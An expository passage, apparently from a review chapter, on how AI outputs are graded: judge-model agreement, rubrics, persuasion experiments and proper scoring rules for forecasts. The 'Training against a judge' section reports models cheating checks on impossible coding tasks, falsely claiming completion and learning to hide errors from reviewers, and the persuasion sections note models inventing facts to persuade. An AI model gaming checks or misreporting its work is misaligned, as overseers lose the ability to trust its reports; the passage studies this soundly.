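Many reference labels can reverse when the pool of raters changes, as Jha found with crowdworkers and experts. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. In *Evaluative Fingerprints*, Nasser (2026) had nine judges score 120 items on a rubric, a list of criteria scored one by one, and repeated the exercise three times. Each judge was consistent with itself, but agreement between judges was close to chance (alpha = 0.042). The differences were so regular that a classifier could identify the judge from its scores alone 77 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. Nasser concludes that each judge scores according to its own stable theory of quality.

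That conclusion may go too far, because a low alpha can also come from differences in strictness. In an invented example, one judge gives three leaflets scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the leaflets in the same order. But the squared difference between the judges is 4 on every leaflet, and the average squared difference between any two of the six scores is also 4, so alpha is 1 − 4/4 = 0. Nasser's judges differed in both strictness and the criteria they emphasised. If the council only wants to know which leaflet is better, a difference in strictness doesn't matter, but a difference in emphasis can change the winner.

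Huang and colleagues' results are more favourable to using a single judge. They had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same replies that Claude Opus 4.6 had graded. On single replies, pairs of judges agreed with kappas between 0.49 and 0.72, but their rankings of the models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. The rankings were easier to agree on because the models differed widely, breaking the rules in anywhere from about 14 to 67 per cent of checks. Models with similar violation rates could change order depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 put the rate at 34.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 40.2 per cent for the older GPT-4o, while Gemini 3.1 Pro put them at 35.9 and 35.5 per cent.

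The judges' absolute rates differed more. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude Opus 4.6 on every model, by up to 12.8 points. A judge may also favour models from its own family. After Huang and colleagues adjusted for differences in general strictness, Claude Opus 4.6 was still about 4 points more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards itself and other Claude Opus models, although a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little sign of this.

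Nakamura and colleagues offer another reply to the worry about whose standard the judge applies. They attribute much of the disagreement to unclear texts and instructions, which cause difficulty for both people and models. They compared each model with one author at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two authors agreed. In the seven studies with better human agreement, the models matched the remaining author on 89 per cent of texts where the other two agreed and on 66 per cent where they disagreed. There were only two possible labels, so when the other two disagreed, the remaining author was always in the majority. The models therefore matched the majority on about two-thirds of the texts that divided the authors, compared with the half expected by chance.

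Clearer instructions helped. For one study, on whether advisers were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues added definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the authors rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with them reached between 0.54 and 0.64, although two small models got worse with the longer instructions. Adding definitions works when everyone would accept any sensible one. If the council defined good advice as advice that cuts traffic at the lowest cost, its judge and its raters would agree more, but the definition would have decided the question against residents who care most about fairness before any advice was graded.

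Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts stay unclear even under the best instructions. Suppose that out of 100 pieces of advice, 55 are clearly good, 25 are clearly bad and 20 could reasonably go either way. The share of good advice then lies between 55 per cent, if all the unclear pieces are bad, and 75 per cent, if they are all good. The range shows the uncertainty, but if most of the advice is contested, it becomes too wide to help the council choose between two systems.

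### Whether a judge can predict disagreement

If a judge could identify which answers divide people, the council could send those answers to residents and leave the rest to the judge. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, point out that the usual validation doesn't test for this. A judge counts as reliable once it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, even if it can't predict where they disagree.

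*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tests this on hate speech, emotion in social media posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. Models received an item and the raters' guidelines, then predicted what share of raters had chosen a given label. One measure is how well the predicted amount of disagreement tracks the real amount, and the other is the average distance between predicted and actual shares. Both are necessary because if 20 per cent of residents find a leaflet misleading and the judge predicts 80 per cent (invented figures), it gets the amount of disagreement right but reverses the majority.

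Ni and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at matching human ratings where people disagreed most. They compared models trained on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, with models built on the same base but trained on human preferences. On items where at least a third of the raters dissented, the reasoning-trained models came closer to the human ratings in only 18 per cent of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, most of which divide people less, they came closer in 62 per cent. The preference-trained models did better in 70 per cent of comparisons on the divisive items when they wrote out their reasoning first, so thinking before answering was not itself the problem. A plausible explanation is that practice on problems with one right answer teaches a model to expect every problem to have one.

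These win rates show how often one kind of model was better, but not by how much. The tested models belong to the DeepSeek-R1 generation of early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The study also shows that running one judge repeatedly is a poor way to imitate a panel of residents, a lesson that depends less on the model generation. In 98 per cent of comparisons on divisive items, asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label worked better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers.

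Differences between judge models are more useful as a warning that human coders may disagree, and a council with only one judge can't provide that warning. Among the studies with better agreement that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, two randomly drawn models gave different labels 7.5 per cent of the time when the human coders were unanimous and 25 per cent of the time when the coders split.

### Rubrics and the meaning of quality

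Someone can accept that a judge model only reproduces people's opinions and still defend using one. If the council wants to know whether residents find the leaflet pleasant to read, it needs a grade that matches residents' opinions. Where a right answer exists, as with the traffic forecast, raters can share a mistake, but people who grade by hand are no less likely to make it than a judge trained to match them. The objection that a judge only reproduces opinions therefore seems to count against human grading as much as against judge models.

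This objection defeats the case for replacing the automated judge with a single human grader, but it is a less convincing defence of relying on one judge for everything. A council that hires different raters next year may discover its old raters' mistakes, whereas an automated judge with the same mistake will repeat it on every answer for as long as the council uses that judge. The objection also shows that the council needs to define quality before it can check whether either kind of grader measures it.

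A rubric is the usual way to do so. The council could turn each part of its definition of good advice into a separate question, such as whether the recommendation specifies who bears the costs. A judge can answer the questions one at a time, and the council can see which answer lowered the grade. It can also find out which questions the judge can't be trusted to answer.

Huang and colleagues used a rubric of nine forbidden behaviours for open-ended conversation. In a second comparison with human annotators, they took 20 replies for each behaviour. Over all nine, the result was weaker than in their first study, and some of the single behaviours were much worse. The table shows four of them, with Cohen's kappa for each pairing:

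| Behaviour | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a personal life | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Going along with doubtful claims | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Prolonging the conversation needlessly | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| All nine behaviours | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

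The judge's performance clearly varied a lot between behaviours, which the pooled kappa of 0.65 does not show. It was excellent at spotting when a chatbot claimed to have a sister or a flat, but mediocre at deciding whether praise was excessive, which people judged fairly consistently. The figures for individual behaviours are rough because each is based on twenty replies.

The table also shows that judges can interpret the same written criterion differently. Given the same wording, over the full set of replies, GPT-5.4 found attempts to prolong the conversation in 79 per cent of the replies it checked for them, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49 per cent. Huang and colleagues had revised that wording until Claude Opus 4.6 gave the verdicts they wanted, which probably inflates its agreement with people and puts the other judges at a disadvantage.

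Making a criterion easier to apply can make it less informative. In pilot studies, Subasic and colleagues found that people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the team asked only whether a reply was reasonable, yes or no. This made rating easier, but an excellent reply and a barely adequate one receive the same score.

Someone also has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules reflect choices that not everyone shares, and their results show that different weights can change the ranking even when every verdict stays the same. Grok 4.7 had the lowest overall violation rate, 13.8 per cent, compared with 30.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. But on replies to users who seemed to take the chatbot for a real person, Grok 4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI system in 53.1 per cent of checks, compared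 with 21.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. If an evaluator who cared especially about disclosure gave that rate a weight of 35 per cent and the overall rate 65 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 would have the lower combined rate, at 27.4 per cent compared with 27.6 for Grok 4.7.

The council would face the same choice. Its rubric might have one criterion for the expected fall in traffic and another for the cost to low earners. Two councillors who disagree about the charge could agree on every score and still prefer different recommendations because they weight the criteria differently. Stating the weights as numbers helps somewhat, since the council can publish them and residents can challenge them. But the judge can't settle what the weights should be, and if it gives only an overall grade, nobody can see the weights it applied.

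### Judges that output a distribution

Another approach is to train the judge to predict how a group of raters would divide. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, train models to reproduce the whole distribution of human ratings. Their main training signal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a predicted distribution q lies from an observed distribution p:

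KL(p, q) = sum over the possible ratings of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose 60 per cent of residents call the recommendation good and 40 per cent call it bad. A judge that predicts 90 and 10 per cent has a divergence of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. One that predicts 55 and 45 per cent has a divergence of about 0.005. If the judges were scored only against the majority label, both would be marked correct, so training would not correct the first judge's overconfidence.

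Developers rarely know the true distribution of opinion, because they have only a few ratings per item. If 60 per cent of residents would call a recommendation good, a random sample of five would still produce a majority for "bad" 32 per cent of the time. Training a judge to match those five ratings exactly would teach it sampling noise. To keep the judge from fitting the few observed ratings too closely, Chen and colleagues use adversarial training, which generally means training a model to cope with deliberately worsened versions of its data. They report that their judge matches human distributions better than both commercial models and judges trained on single ratings.

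A distributional judge addresses part of the argument against automated judging. It can represent a minority of 40 per cent and show the council which answers residents would probably dispute. However, if raters had to pick one option when they found several reasonable, the distribution won't show that they also accepted the others. A judge trained on a panel of city residents would also predict only the opinions of city residents, leaving out commuters from outside the city, who weren't on the panel.

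A distribution also doesn't separate popularity from truth. In 1880, a perfect distributional judge would have reported that nearly all physicists approved of the aether. Finally, a developer who wants to choose between two recommendations, or train a model to write better ones, usually has to turn the distribution back into one number. The
training data can't determine whether that number should be the average, which favours an answer that most people like, or the lowest approval in any group, which favours an answer that no group hates.

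### Training against a judge

Developers also use judges during training, rewarding a model for answers that receive high grades. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of training changes which errors remain in the work of AI agents that do safety research under human review. The agents learn from feedback to produce work that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. The paper doesn't measure this effect. Applying the argument to judge models is a further step, though a natural one, since they have blind spots too.

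In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 contain a wrong traffic figure and another 100 understate the cost to low earners. The judge catches 90 per cent of the wrong figures but only 10 per cent of the understated costs. If the developer discards every recommendation the judge flags, 10 wrong figures and 90 understated costs remain. Understated costs rise from half of all errors to nine-tenths, but the total number of errors falls from 200 to 100, so the judge has improved the recommendations overall.

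Concentrated errors are therefore not necessarily more numerous. They do harm if the council takes a high grade as evidence that few errors remain, or if training makes the hidden errors more common. For example, a recommendation may sound more decisive if it passes quickly over the cost to low earners. If the judge rewards decisiveness, a model trained against it will learn to leave out that cost more often, and the number of understated costs could rise well above 100 while the grades improve.

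There is some evidence that current models will fake success when they can't achieve it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the checks 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These results don't confirm that errors concentrate where a judge would miss them, because the developers caught every case they counted.

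Results from *EUDAIMONIA* are mildly reassuring. Huang and colleagues published their opening test messages in May 2026, and the two models with the lowest violation rates, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, came out in September, so their developers could have tailored them to those messages. But both models also did best on conversations that the researchers had kept secret, and all three judges put them in the top two places on the published messages. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained the models on anything resembling these rules, so this is a weak test of what such training would do. All three judges were also poor at recognising flattery, so a model that had learned a kind they all miss would look better to all three.

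The council can look directly for errors that a model has learned to hide from the judge. These errors will be in the answers with the highest grades, but human reviewers usually receive the answers that the judge marks as doubtful. Reviewers should also spend some of their time on the highest-graded answers.

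## Measuring persuasion by its effect on people

The council can have a judge model grade its leaflet. It can also show the leaflet to residents and see whether they change their minds. Before running that test, it has to decide what it means by "persuasive", because researchers use the word for at least four things.

### Four meanings of persuasiveness

Persuasiveness can mean how convincing a text seems to someone who judges it. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), a judge model reads a conversation and scores the persuader from 1 to 5. The description of a 3 mentions reasoned arguments, responses to concerns and flexibility, but a persuader can show all of these without changing anyone's mind. *MA²P* (2026) compares a judge model with two computer science students, who said which of two persuaders did better but were not the people being persuaded. It reports moderate agreement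 (a weighted kappa of 0.549).

The word can also mean how much a message changes people's attitudes, or whether it gets them to do something, such as buy a bus pass. Finally, it can mean persuading by legitimate means. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which openly engages people's reasoning with arguments and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits it, for example through deception.

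One message can rank differently on each measure. Suppose the council tests three leaflets (all figures invented):

| Leaflet | Convincingness, rated by a panel (0–10) | Rise in support for the charge (points) | Extra bus passes sold per 1,000 readers | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a carefully argued case | 8.1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B: how to buy a discounted bus pass | 5.4 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| C: a case that includes a false promise to halve asthma | 7.0 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

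The panel prefers leaflet A, B sells the most passes, and C wins the most support but is the only one that deceives its readers. C's success is plausible because in Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), models wrote the most persuasive arguments overall when their instructions allowed them to invent facts and sources.

### The randomised experiment

To measure a change in attitude, the council could ask 800 residents to rate their support for the charge from 0 to 100. It would then assign each of them at random to read either the leaflet or, as a control, a leaflet about recycling, and ask everyone again afterwards. Suppose support rises by 9 points on average among the 400 who read the leaflet and by 2 points among the 400 controls, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 (all invented figures). The estimated effect is 9 − 2 = 7 points. Its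 standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, is

√(20²/400 + 20²/400) ≈ 1.4

The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 7 ± 1.96 × 1.4, or about 4.2 to 9.8 points.

Without a control group, the council would have credited the leaflet with 2 points of change that happened anyway. Random assignment matters too, because residents who chose to read the leaflet might have been more open to the charge from the start. Even with both, some residents may say they support the charge out of politeness, since people who have just read a leaflet in favour of it can guess which answer the council would like.

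Comparing two leaflets usually takes more people than comparing one leaflet with no leaflet, because the difference in effect is likely to be smaller. With the same standard deviation, an interval of ±2 points would require about 770 readers for each leaflet.

Anthropic's 2024 study used a simpler version of this design. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, shifted ratings about as much as arguments by human writers, and the difference was not statistically significant. As a control for ratings that shift for no reason, the researchers also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and ratings barely changed. This is a weak control for politeness, because people who wouldn't change their rating of an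 indisputable fact might still change their rating of a policy question, such as how to regulate AI companions, to please the researchers.

### AI against expert persuaders

The human writers in that study had no particular expertise in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with much stronger opponents. It reports four preregistered experiments (the researchers published each plan before collecting data), with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to persuade.

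In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic, so they experienced chatting without the persuasion. The analysis adjusted for each participant's initial attitude and for the issue. It also allowed for differences between individual persuaders, because conversations with the same debater aren't independent tests of debaters in general.

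The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The best performers among the selected laypeople, canvassers and debaters could win up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control conversation, and how many points further the AI systems moved people:

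| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) | AI lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers among 1,154 in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
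| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after two 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 95 per cent interval for the 4.6-point lead over elite debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1. The 4.1 in the last row isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a comparison within a single experiment. Calculated in the same way as the 4.1, the lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50 per cent more claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

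The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length. The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the restriction, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

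Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the volume of information. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without the restriction. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. But conversations with more claims also differed in other ways, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims alone.

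The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. This ratio compares the increases, not the total donations, and it is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

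Something that changes attitudes may still not change behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI system's effects on the two could be uncorrelated, and conversations dense with information were less effective at prompting political action. They therefore gave the AI a different strategy for the donation experiment, built around what a single donation achieves.

Most of the effect on attitudes also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. Still, politeness towards a researcher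 can't easily explain an effect on attitudes that lasts for months. If the leaflet's 7 points faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, about 1 point would remain at a vote ten months later.

These experiments used only text, which suits an AI system that can write 294 words in a second. The canvassers may be more persuasive in person, where listeners can see them and may warm to them. The chat software also stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed the human persuaders. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the most anyone could give away was £1. The experiments don't show how an AI system would compare with a neighbour on the doorstep, or how repeated conversations over a whole campaign would affect people.

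### Differences between models

Hackenburg and colleagues' main results treat AI systems as a group, but a council choosing a model needs to know how they differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The issues were raising the US federal minimum wage and giving illegal immigrants access to in-state college tuition. The outcome was whether a participant supported the policy, so an effect of 0.19 means a net change of 19 people in every 100 compared with a placebo group.

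In the first experiment, chatbots arguing for the immigration policy had an average effect of 0.203, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the median conversation had seven turns and the chatbot could respond to what the participant said. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would write a better advertisement.

The second experiment tested four models, each with two kinds of instruction. A plain prompt simply asked the model to persuade the participant, and an information prompt told it to do so with facts and evidence. The table gives the effects across both issues:

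| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 | 0.147 |
| Grok 4 | 0.104 | 0.137 | 0.118 |

Chen, Kalla and Le emphasise that the ranking is stable across issues, with Claude at the top and Grok at the bottom. It is much less stable across prompts, with GPT-5 first under the plain prompt and last under the information prompt. The estimates are also too imprecise to separate models with similar scores. On the minimum wage, where they were most precise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.167, GPT-5 0.145 and Grok 4 0.107, each with a standard error of 0.014. The standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.02 at most, so the 0.060 gap between Claude and Grok is unlikely to be chance, but the 0.022 gap between Claude and GPT-5 could be. All four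 models date from 2025, so the council shouldn't expect their successors to rank in the same order.

The two research teams also got different results on whether information persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le had a model rate how prominently each conversation used sources and numbers, and found that the ratings had almost no relation to attitude change. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest relation. One team counted claims while the other rated prominence, and neither analysis shows what caused the change. The council would do better to test a fact-heavy leaflet on its own residents than to assume that facts will persuade them.

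### Simulated audiences

Experiments with people are slow and can be expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour. A cheaper substitute is a simulated audience, in which a language model plays the person being persuaded and reports whether that person's opinion has changed.

Anthropic tried something similar in 2024 and reported that the models' scores "did not correlate well" with human judgements, without giving a figure. The researchers suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires. There is a simpler possibility. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, counts 1,313 arguments with only three human ratings each, nearly all from different people. Suppose that arguments differ in true persuasiveness with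 a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, and that individual readers' changes vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures). The variance of an average of three readers is then 0.09 from the arguments and 1/3 from the readers. Even a perfect prediction of each argument's true effect would correlate with those averages at only

√(0.09 / (0.09 + 1/3)) ≈ 0.46

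A low correlation could therefore come from noisy human scores as well as from bad models, and Anthropic's remark doesn't settle which.

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView offers a cleaner test because the person whose view is at stake judges the arguments. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster marks any reply that changed their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. Their agreement with the real posters beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

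Exactly half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50 per cent however often a model accepts a reply. The kappas therefore mean the models were right about 54 to 59 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted far more replies than it wrongly rejected, and GLM-4.7 did the reverse. Replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post's were more likely to persuade people, but the models were less likely to accept them.

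The labels are also flawed, because a poster may never have read an unmarked reply, or may have read it after another reply had already changed their mind. A person who knew no more about the poster than the models did might struggle to predict the outcome too. But even if the task is hard for everyone, a model that is right 59 per cent of the time can't substitute for an individual reader.

Two other studies had more encouraging results. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) also used ChangeMyView, but with a different collection of conversations. Its judge model scored each conversation's effect on a nine-point scale. The model had an AUC of 96.0 per cent, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful conversation above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Chance would give 50 per cent.

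This result seems at odds with the low kappas because the judge had an easier task. The conversations apparently included the poster's last message, since the researchers removed it for their next test. The judge could therefore have relied on statements such as "you've convinced me" without any insight into persuasion. When a model playing the poster wrote the last message instead, the AUC fell to 66.9 if the model had a profile built from the poster's activity and writing style, and to 60.5 if it didn't.

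| What the model did | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted whether a single reply would change the poster's view | The poster's verdict | Kappa 0.079 to 0.178 (54 to 59% correct) |
| Scored a real conversation | The poster's verdict | AUC 96.0 |
| Wrote the poster's last message, which a judge then scored | The poster's verdict | AUC 66.9 |
| Took a person's place in a new conversation | A judge's score of the person's own conversation | Correlation 0.45 |

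For a yes-or-no verdict on equal numbers of successes and failures, the AUC equals the share of correct answers. The fair comparison is therefore between 54 to 59 per cent in one study and 66.9 in the other. Longer conversations, a profile of the poster and a nine-point score could plausibly explain the gap, so the two results hardly conflict.

The last row of the table comes from a small study in which five people held 50 conversations with a persuader model and simulated versions of them did the same. Han and colleagues take the correlation of 0.45 as support for using simulated people. Even if the 50 pairs of conversations were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.65, and they aren't independent, because only five people took part. A judge model scored both sets of conversations, so the comparison doesn't use the participants' own reports of whether they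 had changed their minds.

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (*Persuade Me if You Can*, 2025) have a model rate its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 as another model argues with it. They divide the change in agreement by the largest change possible in that direction. A model that moves from 2 to 4 scores (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) ≈ 0.67, and one that moves from 2 to 1 scores −1. They report that human annotations consistently align with these self-reports, and that their findings match earlier human studies. Annotators can confirm that a model's rating fits what it wrote, but that doesn't show that a person would have moved as far. This result is also compatible with the low kappas, because it concerns a different question.

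Dementaviciute and colleagues found that how models rank depends heavily on the method used to measure persuasion. They ran nine automated methods on the same fifteen models. The average rank correlation between the eight methods that gave reliable scores was only 0.25, and among the five most advanced models it was zero. One of the nine, a version of Bozdag and colleagues' method, ranked the models much as tests of general knowledge and instruction-following did (a correlation of 0.90). Its ranking was closer to those tests than to any other persuasion method.

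Part of the disagreement came from models that declined to manipulate. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of the five methods that test rational persuasion, but last or second to last on each of the three reliable tests of manipulation. When asked to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs that argued as asked, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent. A model that is able to manipulate can therefore score low on manipulation because it refuses.

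How stubborn a simulated audience is depends partly on how the researcher sets it up. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) stopped instructing simulated listeners to resist because their replies were biased and repetitive. The council could use simulated residents to screen out leaflets that are confusing or off the point, then test the rest on real residents. Simulating 10,000 residents instead of 100 would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the model's mistakes about residents.

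### Truth and fairness

Even a perfect measurement of persuasion doesn't show that the message was true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change. Participants seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

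Accuracy therefore needs its own score. Hackenburg and colleagues used a program that extracts each checkable claim from a conversation and searches the web for evidence about it. The council could do this by hand for a leaflet, and it should report the result next to the effect on attitudes instead of combining them. If leaflet C makes four claims and one, the promise about asthma, is false, multiplying its effect by its accuracy gives 9 × 0.75 = 6.75. That is still more than double the 3 points of leaflet A, which makes no false claims. If the council instead requires every leaflet to be accurate, it will reject C however persuasive it is.

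A leaflet can also be unfair without containing a false sentence, for example by leaving out the cost to low earners. The council can measure how much the omission affects support by giving some residents the leaflet and others the same leaflet with the cost added. If support rises by 7 points with the first version and by 2 with the second (invented figures), 5 of the 7 points depend on leaving the cost out. Residents may still disagree about whether the council should win support that way.

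## Scoring forecasts that come to an outcome

The council's traffic forecast is easier to grade than its leaflet because the forecast can eventually be checked against actual traffic. Suppose the AI system's 70 per cent probability is for the precisely worded question of whether weekday traffic into the charging zone will fall by at least 10 per cent (the figures are invented). Once the traffic has been counted, a formula turns the probability and the outcome into a score, and councillors will calculate the same score whether they support or oppose the charge.

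People still have to choose which questions to ask, word them and decide their official answers, and they can disagree about each of these.

### Wording and resolution

A question's resolution is the moment it receives its official answer and the rule that determines that answer. A good rule names a source that will settle the matter. *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of asking whether 2027 will be "especially hot". A better question is whether NASA's GISTEMP temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record.

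The source named to settle a question can still fail. If the counter on the north bridge breaks for six weeks, the council must either estimate the missing vehicles or annul the question (cancel it without a score). It should decide which before anyone makes a forecast, because afterwards each side will know which choice favors its own forecast.

Disputes also arise when the sources work. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. Forecasting therefore still needs a judge with the authority to rule on such cases, though only on a narrow question of fact.

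### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The council's forecast of 0.7 will score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if traffic falls enough and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

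To see why this rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. She expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the forecaster's report, p. The term (p − q)² is her penalty for reporting something other than her belief, q, and it is zero only when p = q. If she believes the probability is 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25.

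Absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, isn't a proper score. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which for a belief of 0.7 equals 0.7 − 0.4p. This keeps falling until p reaches 1, so a forecaster who is 70 per cent sure does best by claiming to be certain. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent, has a related fault, since it gives forecasts of 51 and 99 per cent the same credit.

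The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and values closer to zero are better. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = q, so it is proper too. The table shows all three expected scores for a forecaster who believes 0.7:

| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
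|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The two proper rules differ most in how they score confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1. The logarithmic score has no lower limit: a forecaster who gives 99 per cent to something that doesn't happen scores −4.6, and one who gives 99.9 per cent scores −6.9. The logarithmic score therefore suits a user for whom false certainty is disastrous, but a single wrongly resolved question can ruin a good forecaster's average.

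Paleka and colleagues work out how a forecaster should allow for the risk that the official answer is wrong. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a fraction η of official answers are wrong. Under these assumptions, even someone who knew every true probability could improve her expected logarithmic score by never reporting a probability below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1/(1 + 2η). If 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, those limits are about 9 and 91 per cent.

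The Brier score has the same weakness in a milder form. If 5 per cent of official answers are wrong, an event that is certain to happen has a 95 per cent chance of an official "yes", so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 95 per cent. Both rules reward an honest forecast of the official answer, which may differ from what happened.

### Calibration

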